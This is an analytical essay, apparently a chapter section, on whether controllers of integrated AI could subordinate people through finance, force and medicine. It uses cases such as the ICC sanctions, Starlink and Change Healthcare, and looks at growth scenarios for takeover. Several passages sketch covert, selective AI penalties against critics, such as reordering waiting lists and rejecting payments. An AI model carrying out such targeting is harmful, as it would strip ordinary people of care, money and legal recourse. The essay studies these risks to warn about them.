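Governments have used control over payments against whole countries. In 2010, 19 Iranian banks and another 25 Iranian institutions used SWIFT, the messaging network for international payments. Early in 2012, a US Senate committee backed a plan for sanctions on SWIFT if it kept serving them. The European Union, which had its own worries about Iran's nuclear programme, then banned such services, and SWIFT disconnected the banks, a step it had never taken before. Ordinary Iranians, few of whom had any influence over nuclear policy, could then hardly send money abroad through their banks.

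Farrell and Newman report that getting back into SWIFT became one of Iran's main demands in the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement. This is the clearest sign that exclusion can change what a government does. But Iran bargained for something in return, and it also faced other sanctions, so it is hard to say how much exclusion from SWIFT contributed.

When the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, the European Union opposed using SWIFT against Iran again. SWIFT has its headquarters in Belgium, an EU member, but it removed important Iranian institutions from its network after the United States threatened it with sanctions. SWIFT said publicly that it did this to protect the stability of the financial system.

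US sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court (ICC) show what exclusion does to individuals. The court, in The Hague, tries people for war crimes, genocide and other grave offences. The United States has never joined it and objects to its investigations of Americans and Israelis. In February 2025, the United States imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. By August 2026, those sanctioned included nine of the court's 18 judges and both deputy prosecutors, according to AP's *ICC slams US decision to sanction the court’s president* (2026).

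Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, lost the use of her credit cards, and Amazon's voice assistant stopped responding to her. Heise online's *How a French judge was digitally cut off by the USA* reports that Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal closed the accounts of her French colleague Nicolas Guillou, and that Expedia cancelled his bookings, even for hotels in France. According to *Life under sanctions*, the Slovenian judge Beti Hohler told members of the European Parliament that without a credit card she sometimes couldn't buy a plane ticket or subscribe to a newspaper online. Courthouse News reports that some targets lost bank accounts outside the United States and that the sanctions also affected their families.

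These judges are a good example of non-participants because they have no vote in the United States and work for a court that it refuses to join. The sanctions reached them because companies were afraid. For example, a European bank may close a judge's account to protect its American business, even though the sanctions don't bind the bank directly (Verfassungsblog, 2025).

A very small risk to a bank's American business can be enough for it to close a sanctioned judge's account, even if its managers have nothing against her and don't agree with the sanctions. Suppose the bank makes €500 a year from her account and €500 million a year in the United States. If keeping the account adds a one in 500,000 chance of losing a year of American profits, the expected loss is €1,000, twice what the bank makes from the account in a year.

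The most famous and most disputed incident is the ICC prosecutor's loss of his email. *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025), an AP article published that May, cited court staff who said that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft didn't answer AP's request for comment. It later told other journalists that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, though it acknowledged that the sanctioned official had lost access to them. Late in 2025, a Newsday article still stated that Microsoft had cancelled the address. The two accounts agree that Khan lost his email but differ over whether Microsoft cut him off or the court disconnected him to protect everyone else. The difference matters for how much power the supplier has, because if the court did it, the threat was enough without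 Microsoft having to act.

On 9 October 2026, the United States extended its sanctions to the entire International Criminal Court. Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke of "cutting off their resources and crippling their ability to operate against us", according to Ya Libnan's *International Criminal Court ‘firmly rejects’ new US sanctions* (2026). Human Rights Watch warns in *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026) that the court could lose the companies it relies on for banking, technology and travel.

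But the court had time to prepare. It had already replaced Microsoft software with open-source programs and made new arrangements for banking and health insurance, according to Financial Express' *US imposes fresh sanctions on ICC* (2026). The US Treasury also granted a six-month grace period and exempted some transactions, including some involving software and telecommunications.

The sanctions have made life miserable for the judges but haven't yet made the court obey. Rubio said the sanctions could change if the court and its members addressed American concerns, and the court has so far answered that it will continue its work. Five countries announced within a year that they would leave the court, though American pressure may not have been the reason. The court had earlier given less priority to an investigation of alleged crimes by American soldiers in Afghanistan, and outsiders can't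 easily tell whether sanctions during Donald Trump's first term influenced that decision.

Heavy use of a chokepoint also gives others a reason to find a way around it. European politicians began discussing their own payment channels in 2018, when the United States left the Iran agreement, and American restrictions on the Chinese company ZTE encouraged China to make more of its own chips. Farrell and Newman point out in *The Weaponized World Economy* that some states have acquired chokepoints themselves. In *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, Farrell quotes Rubio's complaint that China had "cornered the market" for rare earths, metals needed for many high-tech products. A country can use such control to retaliate, but an individual judge has no similar leverage.

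AI could make financial exclusion much more precise. Today, someone has to compile a list of names, and thousands of banks have to check their customers against it. AI that approved payments could apply a different rule to every customer. It could delay a journalist's mortgage, reject a few of her card payments and leave everyone else alone. It could follow her money through friends and relatives who were helping her. If the controllers ran this AI, they wouldn't have to rely on banks enforcing the exclusion for fear of losing business.

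Secrecy would protect the controllers from the kind of lawsuit that Human Rights Watch and three other groups have brought against the ICC sanctions. But it would also make coercion less effective. If the journalist thinks she has been unlucky, she won't know that she is supposed to stop writing. The controllers would have to give her a hint, which can leave evidence. They might do better to let rumours spread that critics have trouble with their banks, so that people guess what is expected and become careful.

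### Armed force: no consent needed from the target

Of the four systems, only armed force works on people who depend on nothing the controllers provide. Soldiers can arrest or shoot someone who keeps her savings in cash, owns no phone and never sees a doctor. Force is therefore also the most direct way to subordinate a country that refuses to use the controllers' AI.

Force has limits, because ruling people takes far more soldiers than defeating an army. The US Army and Marine Corps' counterinsurgency manual of 2006 mentions 20 troops for every 1,000 residents as a common minimum to control a hostile population. By that rule, a country of 10 million people would need 200,000 troops, and the whole world would need about 160 million, many times the size of any army today. The rule is crude, since occupiers have failed with more troops and succeeded with fewer, but it explains why even a crushing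 military advantage hasn't let anyone govern the world.

Armies also depend on hubs, and a private company can own them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Ukrainian government asked Elon Musk for Starlink, the satellite internet service of his company SpaceX. Ukrainian troops soon used it to communicate and operate drones, often where they had no good substitute.

In September 2022, Ukraine sent sea drones to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography, *Elon Musk*, that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off Starlink coverage near the Crimean coast, and that the drones had lost their connection. Musk replied that coverage there was already off, and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it because SpaceX would then have taken part in a major act of war. Isaacson then corrected his account, saying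 that the Ukrainians had believed coverage extended to Crimea and that Musk had declined to extend it.

In July 2025, Reuters reported a different incident from the same month. Three people familiar with the matter said Musk had ordered SpaceX to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine, including areas near Kherson, while Ukrainian troops were trying to retake them. At least a hundred terminals reportedly lost service, and an attempt to surround Russian soldiers failed. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

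The conflict between these accounts matters a lot for judging Musk, since switching off a service during a battle is worse than declining to extend it. It matters less for the argument about control, because even in Musk's version one businessman decided whether another country's navy could carry out an attack. The Ukrainian sailors had no say in his decision, and neither did the Russian sailors whose ships it may have saved.

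But this power was narrow. Musk could withhold a service, but he couldn't tell the Ukrainian army where to fight, and it still retook Kherson in November 2022. He also had to deal with the American government, a major SpaceX customer. In 2023, the Pentagon signed a contract to pay for Starlink in Ukraine, so the service no longer depended only on his goodwill.

Neither incident required AI. Armed forces now use it mostly to sort through intelligence, suggest targets and help plan operations. Some drones can also steer themselves the last stretch to a target if they lose contact with their pilots. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" force and includes a project to develop AI agents for planning and managing battles. In February 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that American forces had used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, in the operation that captured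 the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. The public doesn't know what Claude did in the operation. Suppliers can try to set conditions on how their AI is used, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon.

In all these uses, people still command the operation and carry out most of it. The reported systems make an army faster and better informed, but a few people who controlled them would still need the army.

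Before force could subordinate everyone, AI would also have to provide machines that can patrol streets and search houses, not just destroy tanks, and it would have to identify the people who resist. An occupying army often punishes a whole village because it can't tell who planted a bomb, and this drives more villagers to join the resistance. If the army could identify the culprit from phone records and camera footage, it could leave the others alone, and most of them would have a good reason to stay out of trouble. Better surveillance might therefore let a smaller force control a population than the rule of 20 security personnel per 1,000 residents suggests.

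Even then, force is better at stopping people from acting than at getting skilled work out of them. A drone overhead can keep a crowd from gathering, but it can't easily make a chemist have a good idea. That limit matters little to controllers whose AI does the chemistry, but they would still be vulnerable to a state that can strike back. A country with nuclear weapons could threaten enough damage to deter an attack, even by controllers with much better drones.

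### Medicine: a hold on people who can't wait

A healthy adult can go years without a doctor, but someone with diabetes may need insulin every day and can't postpone treatment until the political situation improves. Controllers could exploit that dependence through medical records, insurance claims, the supply of drugs, or triage (deciding which patients to treat first).

A cyberattack in February 2024 showed how much of the US health system depended on one company. Change Healthcare, which belongs to the insurance group UnitedHealth, passed claims and payments between insurers, hospitals and pharmacies. According to the American Hospital Association, it processed about 15 billion transactions a year and handled one in every three patient records. Criminals logged in with stolen credentials through a portal that didn't require a second proof of identity. On 21 February they encrypted the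 company's systems, and UnitedHealth disconnected them to keep the attack from spreading. Its chief executive, Andrew Witty, later told Congress that he had decided to pay the $22 million ransom.

Hospitals couldn't send bills or check what a patient's insurance covered. In March, the association surveyed almost 1,000 of them. It found that 94% had suffered financially and that a third had seen more than half of their revenue disrupted. Some 74% reported direct effects on patient care, such as delays in getting insurers to authorise necessary treatment. The association is a lobby group and was asking the government for help at the time, but the damage was plainly enormous.

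UnitedHealth eventually estimated that the breach may have exposed the data of about 190 million people, more than half the population. Nobody has a reliable count of how many people went without treatment. Most of the 190 million had probably never heard of Change Healthcare. Their insurers and hospitals had picked it, much as the bus driver's clinic picked its AI.

The attack caused an outage but didn't give the criminals control over which patients would suffer, and they wanted money, not obedience. Hospitals went on treating people. They phoned insurers, filled in paper forms and switched to competing companies, while UnitedHealth and the government advanced them billions of dollars. A controller who closed such a hub to everyone would soon anger the whole country, including his own supporters. To gain obedience, he would have to close it to particular people and keep it open for the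 rest.

Realtid's *Stängda konton* reports, at second hand, that American sanctions on judges of the International Criminal Court affected their health insurance even though they had paid their premiums. If the report is right, a foreign government put a few people's medical cover at risk through the companies that pay their doctors, without needing any power over the doctors themselves.

AI could make such selection routine. If one system read the scans, approved the claims and set the order of the waiting list, its controllers could move a critic from 40th place to 400th without anyone refusing her treatment. The hospital would have trouble proving anything was wrong, because patients move up and down waiting lists every day for good medical reasons. The controllers could also reward loyal officials by moving their sick children to the top.

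Doctors and nurses are the main obstacle to using medicine against people who stay out. Their professional ethics require them to treat patients whatever their politics, and a doctor who has examined a patient may notice that the patient's place on the treatment list makes no sense. This protection weakens as clinics rely on AI to examine patients as well as to rank them, because the doctor then has less independent knowledge on which to base an objection. It is stronger where patients can go to another clinic that uses a different AI supplier.

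People who stay out of the system altogether can still get some kinds of care. A village doctor can set a broken arm and keep her notes on paper. But she can't make insulin, and if the controllers' AI directs the wholesaler that supplies it, her diabetic patients depend on the controllers as much as anyone in the city does.

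## Does joining these systems add power, or points of failure?

When a group controls only one system, people can still turn to others. The judges who lost their credit cards because of American sanctions kept hearing cases. The argument's third premise is that one integrated AI system could cut off those alternatives too. But engineers tend to distrust connections, because a fault in a shared part can spread to everything attached to it. Connecting the systems could therefore give the controllers more power over people or make that power easier to lose.

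### How the exits close

Ana, an imaginary warehouse worker, organises a protest against the people who direct her country's AI, and her bank closes her account the next morning. If this happened today, she would have a difficult month, but her employer could pay her in cash or into her sister's account, and her clinic would treat her and send the bill later. A lawyer could ask a judge with no ties to the bank to make it explain why it closed the account.

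It would go differently if the bank, the warehouse, the clinic and the court all relied on one system and its controllers could give instructions in all four. The payroll software flags the use of her sister's account as an attempt to get around a block. A week later, the warehouse's scheduling program stops offering her shifts. The clinic's booking program requires a deposit she can't pay. She complains to the court, where the same system checks her identity, sorts new cases by urgency and summarises the evidence for the judge. The bank's evidence is a fraud score from that system.

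Coordinated penalties are so effective because they also take away what Ana would rely on after a single penalty. If she loses only her account, she can live on cash wages, and if she loses only her job, she can live on her savings. Losing both at once is much worse than the sum of losing each alone. The controllers might therefore get her to obey by combining penalties that she could have endured one at a time.

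To coordinate the penalties against Ana, the controllers have to know that the bank's customer, the warehouse's employee and the clinic's patient are the same woman. Separate organisations often can't tell, because each has its own number for her and perhaps its own spelling of her name. A single identity across all three lets the controllers match her records and also find her sister. They could also act faster. An instruction to a connected system could take effect before Ana's lawyer had read her email, whereas shutting Iran's banks out of SWIFT took months of public argument.

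The loss of separate institutions is probably the most serious change. A court can normally check a bank because it has different staff, different evidence and different superiors. An honest judge who sees only the summary and the score may still rule against Ana. He could send for the papers and question the bank's manager, but he would need a reason to suspect this one case among hundreds.

A government can coordinate penalties without advanced AI. Since 2013, China's Supreme People's Court has published a list of people who disobey court judgments, often by not paying debts, and airlines and railways refuse to sell them certain tickets. According to official Chinese figures, airlines refused 17.5 million ticket purchases in 2018 under this and related blacklists. The law requires the companies to enforce the court's list, so they don't need to share an AI system with the court. For a state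 like that, integrated AI would mainly make penalties quicker and more selective.

### Four things that organisations can share

People use the word "integration" for several arrangements, and most of them wouldn't let anyone do this to Ana.

Ana's bank and clinic might have the same owner, such as an investment fund. The fund can vote for directors and demand higher profits. But if it wanted the clinic to turn Ana away, it would have to persuade the directors, who would have to instruct a manager, who would have to find a willing receptionist. Any of them could refuse or call a journalist.

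The bank and the clinic might instead buy access to the same AI model. The supplier can withdraw the model or change how it answers. But the bank decides what to ask and what to do with the answer, and the supplier may not know that one of the bank's customers is also one of the clinic's patients.

They might also share data. Whoever controls the shared records can learn a lot about Ana and could harm her by falsifying them, but the clinic's staff would still decide whether to treat her.

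The controllers have command only if they share in the authority to act, meaning that an instruction from one place can block Ana's payment and cancel her appointment without anyone at the bank or the clinic having to agree.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, help to explain why the other arrangements fall short. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires continuously sensing, deciding and intervening. Shared data improve the controllers' sensing and a shared model can influence decisions, but neither lets them intervene. Chin and colleagues add that where independent people run parts of a system, their goals have to match the goals at the top. The managers of an independent clinic, for example, may want to treat Ana even if the controllers do not.

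The weaker arrangements can turn into command over time. An owner can replace managers who resist. If staff approve whatever a shared model recommends, the people who train it make the decisions in practice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that handing decisions to AI doesn't by itself disempower people, because they may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. But these protections only work if people can use them. If the clinic's staff have forgotten how to rank patients themselves, they will struggle to use their right to overrule the AI.

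In an Indian Express column, Sharma and Monalisa note that the American company Palantir sells software for defence, intelligence, immigration and policing, and they argue that public authority increasingly operates through privately built systems. Palantir's customers share a supplier, and some may share data. But an immigration officer takes orders from his agency, not from Palantir. The head of government, who already commands most of the agencies, is best placed to join up these systems.

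### How far integration has gone

*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran, 2026) reports Census Bureau figures showing that 22% of American businesses were using AI at the end of July 2026, up four percentage points since January. The survey covers all businesses with employees except farms, and asks whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. Until November 2025, it asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", so earlier figures aren't comparable. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that in 2025 about 9% of firms were planning to use AI within six months. Part of the apparent jump since then comes from the new wording.

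The 22% figure also understates how many people deal with a business that uses AI, because it counts a corner shop the same as a national bank. In the spring, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees and 33.9% of firms in finance and insurance used AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper on the preceding winter, put the share of firms at 18%, or 32% when weighted by employment.

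By the best-known figures, Anthropic (40%), OpenAI (27%) and Google (21%) together account for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, which let one company's software call another's model. The figures come from *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), published by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. The publication discloses that Menlo is an investor in Anthropic.

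Tully and colleagues surveyed 495 American decision-makers in November 2025, all at companies already using AI. Respondents said how much of their AI work went to each model, and the researchers weighted the answers by company size and compared them with published financial results. The shares therefore approximate spending. They exclude staff typing into a chatbot and the older kinds of AI that banks have long used to detect fraud. Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) had put the same three companies' combined share at only 77% a few months earlier. Some of the rise since then may be real, but the earlier survey had just 150 respondents, according to TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025).

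A competing investor got a different ranking. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of executives at 100 large companies by Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI. OpenAI received about 56% of the spending. Each investor therefore ranked a company it partly owns first. The surveys covered different kinds of customer, so both rankings could be right, but neither reliably shows who leads. In both surveys, a few suppliers dominate. In Wang and colleagues' survey, 81% of the companies were using or testing at least three families of models, so many customers would have an alternative if one supplier cut them off.

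The 88% figure combines three rivals with separate chains of command, and most of their customers haven't given the models much authority to act. Tully and colleagues counted only 16% of large companies' AI deployments as true agents, meaning systems in which a model plans and takes actions, observes the results and adapts. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 66% of firms using AI used it solely to help people with their tasks, and 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. These figures are from late 2025 and early 2026, and agents have improved considerably since. But when Goldman Sachs surveyed graduates of its small-business programme in August 2026, 86% had adopted AI and only 18% used agents, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026).

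A company that put agents in charge of every department would still have connected only its own departments. The surveys don't measure whether anyone can give one instruction to a bank and a clinic at once. They mostly show shared suppliers and models, along with a lot of human approval, which falls well short of the integration the argument depends on.

### When everyone relies on the same thing

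Sharing a model can cause problems even if nobody is trying to control anyone. Computer scientists call many decision-makers' reliance on the same algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with a crop that a single disease can wipe out. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that it can make decisions worse even without an unexpected shock.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own recruiter or with a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available on its list.

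In an example with invented numbers, one applicant in a large pool is outstanding. Each firm's recruiter ranks her first half of the time, independently of the other recruiter. The algorithm ranks her first 60% of the time, second 12% of the time and otherwise far down the list. If both firms use their recruiters, one of them hires her 75% of the time, so each has a 37.5% chance. A firm that switches to the algorithm while its rival doesn't raises its own chance to 45%. Both therefore switch, but they now use the same list, and if she is far down it, neither firm hires her. One of them hires her only 72% of the time, so each firm's chance falls to 36%. If just one firm went back to its recruiter, its chance would fall further, to 35%.

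The damage has a limit, at least when the advice is honest. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when no firm can gain by changing its source of advice, the people hired are together worth at least half as much as under the best possible choice of sources. Their proof considers the people who would be hired under that best choice. If other firms have already taken people worth at least half of the best total, the actual hires are worth at least half too. Otherwise, people worth more than half are still available when the firms that would hire them under the best choice come to choose. Those firms could expect to do at least that well by switching sources, and since no firm gains by switching, they must already be doing at least that well.

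The proof assumes, roughly, that a ranking is more likely than not to put the better of any two applicants first. Kleinberg and colleagues show that without this condition the loss can be unlimited. Controllers who had the algorithm place their critics at the bottom would break the condition on purpose, so the result offers little protection against them. The result also concerns the combined value of everyone hired, which would hardly change if Ana never worked again.

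Monoculture can harm some individuals much more than it harms people on average. If five lenders each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants, and their mistakes are independent, about one good applicant in 3,000 fails to get a loan anywhere. If all five use the same algorithm, one in five does. Real lenders fall somewhere between these extremes. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found that decision-makers who share training data tend to fail the same people. But according to work by Peng and Garg, summarised in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), a shared algorithm can also help applicants find suitable places, though it makes outcomes more variable for people at high risk.

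Buying from different suppliers solves only part of this problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the mistakes that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made on 568 forecasting questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell in perfect step. Some correlation is expected, because an event that surprises everyone will also surprise three good forecasters. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) warns that how much monoculture researchers find depends on how they expect independent models to behave. Still, a bank that consults three models gets fewer than three independent opinions. All three models might misjudge Ana by accident, but excluding her on purpose would require the people in charge of three competing companies to agree.

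The best-known recent failure of a shared component began on 19 July 2024, when the American company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update to its security software. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but it included many that airlines, banks and hospitals depended on. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over several days. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion.

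CrowdStrike's software could crash its customers' computers because they had given the company authority to change those computers without asking each time. That authority lets a company protect or break millions of machines within minutes, and worse people could use it to serve a ruler. CrowdStrike couldn't have used it to rule its customers, however, because they could remove the software, buy from a competitor and sue, as Delta did.

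Financial authorities worry about similar dependence on AI suppliers. In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, listed reliance on a few outside suppliers as one of the main ways AI could endanger the financial system. It also warned that banks using similar models and data might all buy or sell at once. In October 2025, it reported that regulators were still in the early stages of monitoring these risks.

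The Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published a survey of financial firms in November 2024. The three most-named cloud providers made up 73% of all the cloud providers that firms reported, while the three most-named model providers made up 44% of the model providers. The firms might therefore be more exposed to a failed data centre than to a faulty model. Only 2% of their uses of AI made decisions fully autonomously, so as in the American surveys, firms relied on AI much more than they let it act on its own.

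### Who suffers when the system fails

An outage weakens the controllers if they need the lost service immediately and other people can do without it for a while. If the police identify suspects through the same service that banks use to approve payments, an outage stops both at once. People with cash can still buy bread, but the police can't tell who is at a protest. Controllers who still need taxes, customers or public goodwill also have a lot to lose from an outage that lasts for weeks.

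An outage hurts everyone else first if the controllers have reserves and others don't. The controllers can keep a private clinic, a generator and a separate copy of the system. A family may run out of food in a week, and a diabetic may run out of insulin in a month. Long before the controllers suffer, people will want the system back on almost any terms, and the controllers can choose which district to reconnect first. When Change Healthcare's systems failed, hospitals that couldn't send bills took emergency money from the company's owner.

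Controllers who planned ahead could also avoid much of the fragility, because they could control many systems without relying on shared parts that could make them all fail together. One small group might control ten different models in ten data centres, and a fault in one would leave the other nine working. Systems can also fail together without central control, as ten independent banks could if they all used the same model.

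Spare systems also create problems for a small group. Each one needs people or AI to look after it, and somebody has to be able to give orders if the main channel fails. If only one person can give those orders, losing that person or their channel could paralyse the whole arrangement, but if several can, more people might refuse an order or use the system against the others.

Fragility therefore protects people better while the controllers are still gaining power than after they have built up reserves. At present, the businesses in these surveys mostly share suppliers and models without being under common control. If they keep choosing the same few suppliers, ordinary people will face the risk of widespread outages well before anyone can use those connections to rule them.

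## Could the rest of the world catch up, refuse or resist?

People who can switch to another system, or force the controllers to back down, are not subordinate. The argument's fifth premise is that nobody outside the group will do either in time. For that to hold, one company or country would have to pull far ahead, because several companies now compete closely to build the best AI. The two main ideas about how this could happen are that AI could speed up its own development, or that the leader's economy could outgrow everyone else's.

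### When AI does the research

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, compares the growth of human and AI research effort. Human effort grows by less than 5% a year. The computing power AI developers use for their largest training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms make training about three times as efficient each year. Anthropic informally estimates that improvements after the main training, such as better tool use, add perhaps another factor of three. For the best models, the combined effect is like increasing computing power more than 30-fold every year.

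Growth in AI's research effort makes little difference to the world's total while AI does only a small part of the research. Once AI contributes as much as all human researchers, total research effort would start to grow at something like AI's pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

The developer with the best AI could pull further ahead by using it to do AI research and not sharing it with rivals. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner's view that a lead of only months could then be decisive. They also quote a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

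Whether a lead grows like this depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose AIs doing research take 12 months to double their own efficiency, so that the same chips can run twice as many of them. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. In theory, the doublings would become infinitely fast within four years. But if each doubling takes 2.5 times as much work, the second takes 15 months and the third almost 19, so the leader slows down and others have time to catch up.

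Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. AI researchers also need chips for their experiments, and twice as many researchers sharing the same chips won't make discoveries twice as fast. In 2021, Tom Davidson studied a similar feedback loop across the whole economy for the foundation Open Philanthropy and judged explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain". His reasons for doubt included diminishing returns to research and the possibility that a few tasks machines can't do would hold back everything else.

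### Outgrowing everyone else

Davidson later pointed out, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), that a country producing almost everything could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. He calls the piece speculative.

Suppose a country starts with 25% of world output, a third as much as everyone else combined. To reach 99%, it must produce 99 times as much as everyone else, so the ratio of its output to theirs has to grow 297-fold. If its output doubles every year while theirs grows by 5%, the ratio grows by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.05, or about 1.905, each year. Reaching 99% then takes log 297 ÷ log 1.905, or about 8.8 years. If its output grows by 10% a year and theirs by 3%, it takes about 87 years.

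| Leader's yearly growth | Everyone else's yearly growth | Years to reach 50% of world output | Years to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 1.7 | 8.8 |
| 100% | 50% | 3.8 | 19.8 |
| 10% | 3% | 16.7 | 86.6 |

These figures simply assume that the leader grows faster. Davidson also gives a reason why it might. An economy can't quickly turn extra output into extra people, but it could turn it into extra AI and robots, which would produce more output and so pay for still more machines. The larger the economy, the faster it would then grow. A simple equation for this is

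dY/dt = aY²

where Y is output, t is time and a is a constant. Its solution is Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − aY₀t), where Y₀ is the output at the start.

If two economies start at 1.1 and 1 and grow at the same steady percentage rate, the larger stays 10% ahead. Under this equation, when at = 0.9, the smaller has grown to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 and the larger to 1.1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 110, which is 11 times as large. Most of that lead develops near the end. When at = 0.5, the larger economy is only 22% ahead.

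The lead in time never changes. If the 10% head start is worth four months, the elevenfold gap appears after about 40 months, but the smaller economy will still reach 110 only four months after the leader did. The gap in output becomes enormous because the economies are by then growing so much in four months.

### What the growth figures leave out

The equation treats each country as if it lived on its own resources. But countries that trade grow together, so the larger trading bloc pulls ahead. The United States has about a quarter of world output, and the other countries could form a bloc with the rest and outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country would need more than half of world output before it could cut itself off and still win. A country with a big lead in AI may be able to reach that share. Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the industrial revolution,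 and Davidson calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. Together with its allies, the United States already has more than half.

Leaving world trade would be expensive, because no country can make advanced chips alone. Davidson imagines a sudden break that cuts every country's output to a third. A leading country with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards. If its economy doubled every few months, it might accept a short slump in return for lasting dominance.

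A better objection is that others could copy the leader, and Davidson finds it fairly convincing. They can buy, steal or imitate discoveries that the leader has to make itself. OpenAI announced its o1 model with a graph showing that the model did better when it had more time to think, and this made it much easier for others to build something similar. In the table, if copying lets the other countries grow by 50% a year instead of 5%, the leader needs almost 20 years instead of nine.

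To prevent copying, the leader's government would have to stop its companies from selling AI abroad. But most of the world's workers and factories are in other countries, and American companies would compete to sell AI there. An American AI might teach workers in a German factory to build robots, and the robots would then be in Germany. Davidson expects that most manufacturing would happen outside the United States even if the country had a big lead in AI.

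A small group that had already seized power in the leading country could more easily block such sales. Its AI could run the government and much of the economy, and the group wouldn't have to listen to exporters. Davidson considers a coup one way a country might become coordinated enough to outgrow the rest of the world. The fifth premise is therefore more plausible if a few people already control the system, which is the fourth premise.

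Secrets might also become easier to keep. A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that once AI does the research, no human employee will know anything worth leaking, and foreign spies can't get hired by a company staffed by AI. The commenter thinks even a small country with a long enough head start could then outgrow everyone else, unless other countries attacked it or imposed a very strict trade embargo.

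The leader's potential partners may refuse to join if they foresee being left behind themselves. If 51 of 100 equally rich people can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doubts that this worry would stop a single country, because its government could prevent half the economy from breaking away. If a few people run that government, they could also decide who ends up in the losing half.

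The 8.8-year figure also requires enough energy and material for the leader to be producing, by then, more than 110 times what the whole world produces now. Efficiency could improve a lot, but shortages of land, metals or electricity might well end the doubling before then. The usual answer is that growth could continue in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that captured even a small part of the rest could keep growing, and its temporary lead might become permanent. It isn't clear whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of the resources in space.

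A company would have an even harder time. Davidson imagines one with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of machines and factories, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would overtake everyone else in about nine months. If it doubled once a year, as Davidson estimated for the period just after AI matches people at most work, it would need almost nine years. Its rivals and its own government would probably act in that time. He called the outcome unlikely but plausible, and later judged it more likely after considering the more capable AI that might exist by then.

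### How close the race is now

So far, no developer has moved far ahead of the others. The usual measure is how long ago the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer, were as good as today's best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that this lag had averaged four months since January, on an index that combines many tests. Epoch AI describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025, when it found a lag of about three months.

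The newest figure is a little lower. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind. It had matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 reached 64 days before Kimi's weights were released, and another 29 days had passed since that release. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

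These averages probably understate how far open models lag. Developers can prepare for public tests, and *How far behind are open models* found lags of eight to ten months on private tests, against four to six on public ones. The lag is also longer in hacking, which matters a lot for resisting a powerful opponent. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026) puts GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking, six to seven months behind. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had estimated a lag of four to seven months for its predecessor, GLM-5.2, down from six to ten for earlier models. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

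The gap between American and Chinese AI may grow. The United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia, and American developers are getting better at preventing distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of theirs. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reports an estimate that Chinese models could fall nine months behind.

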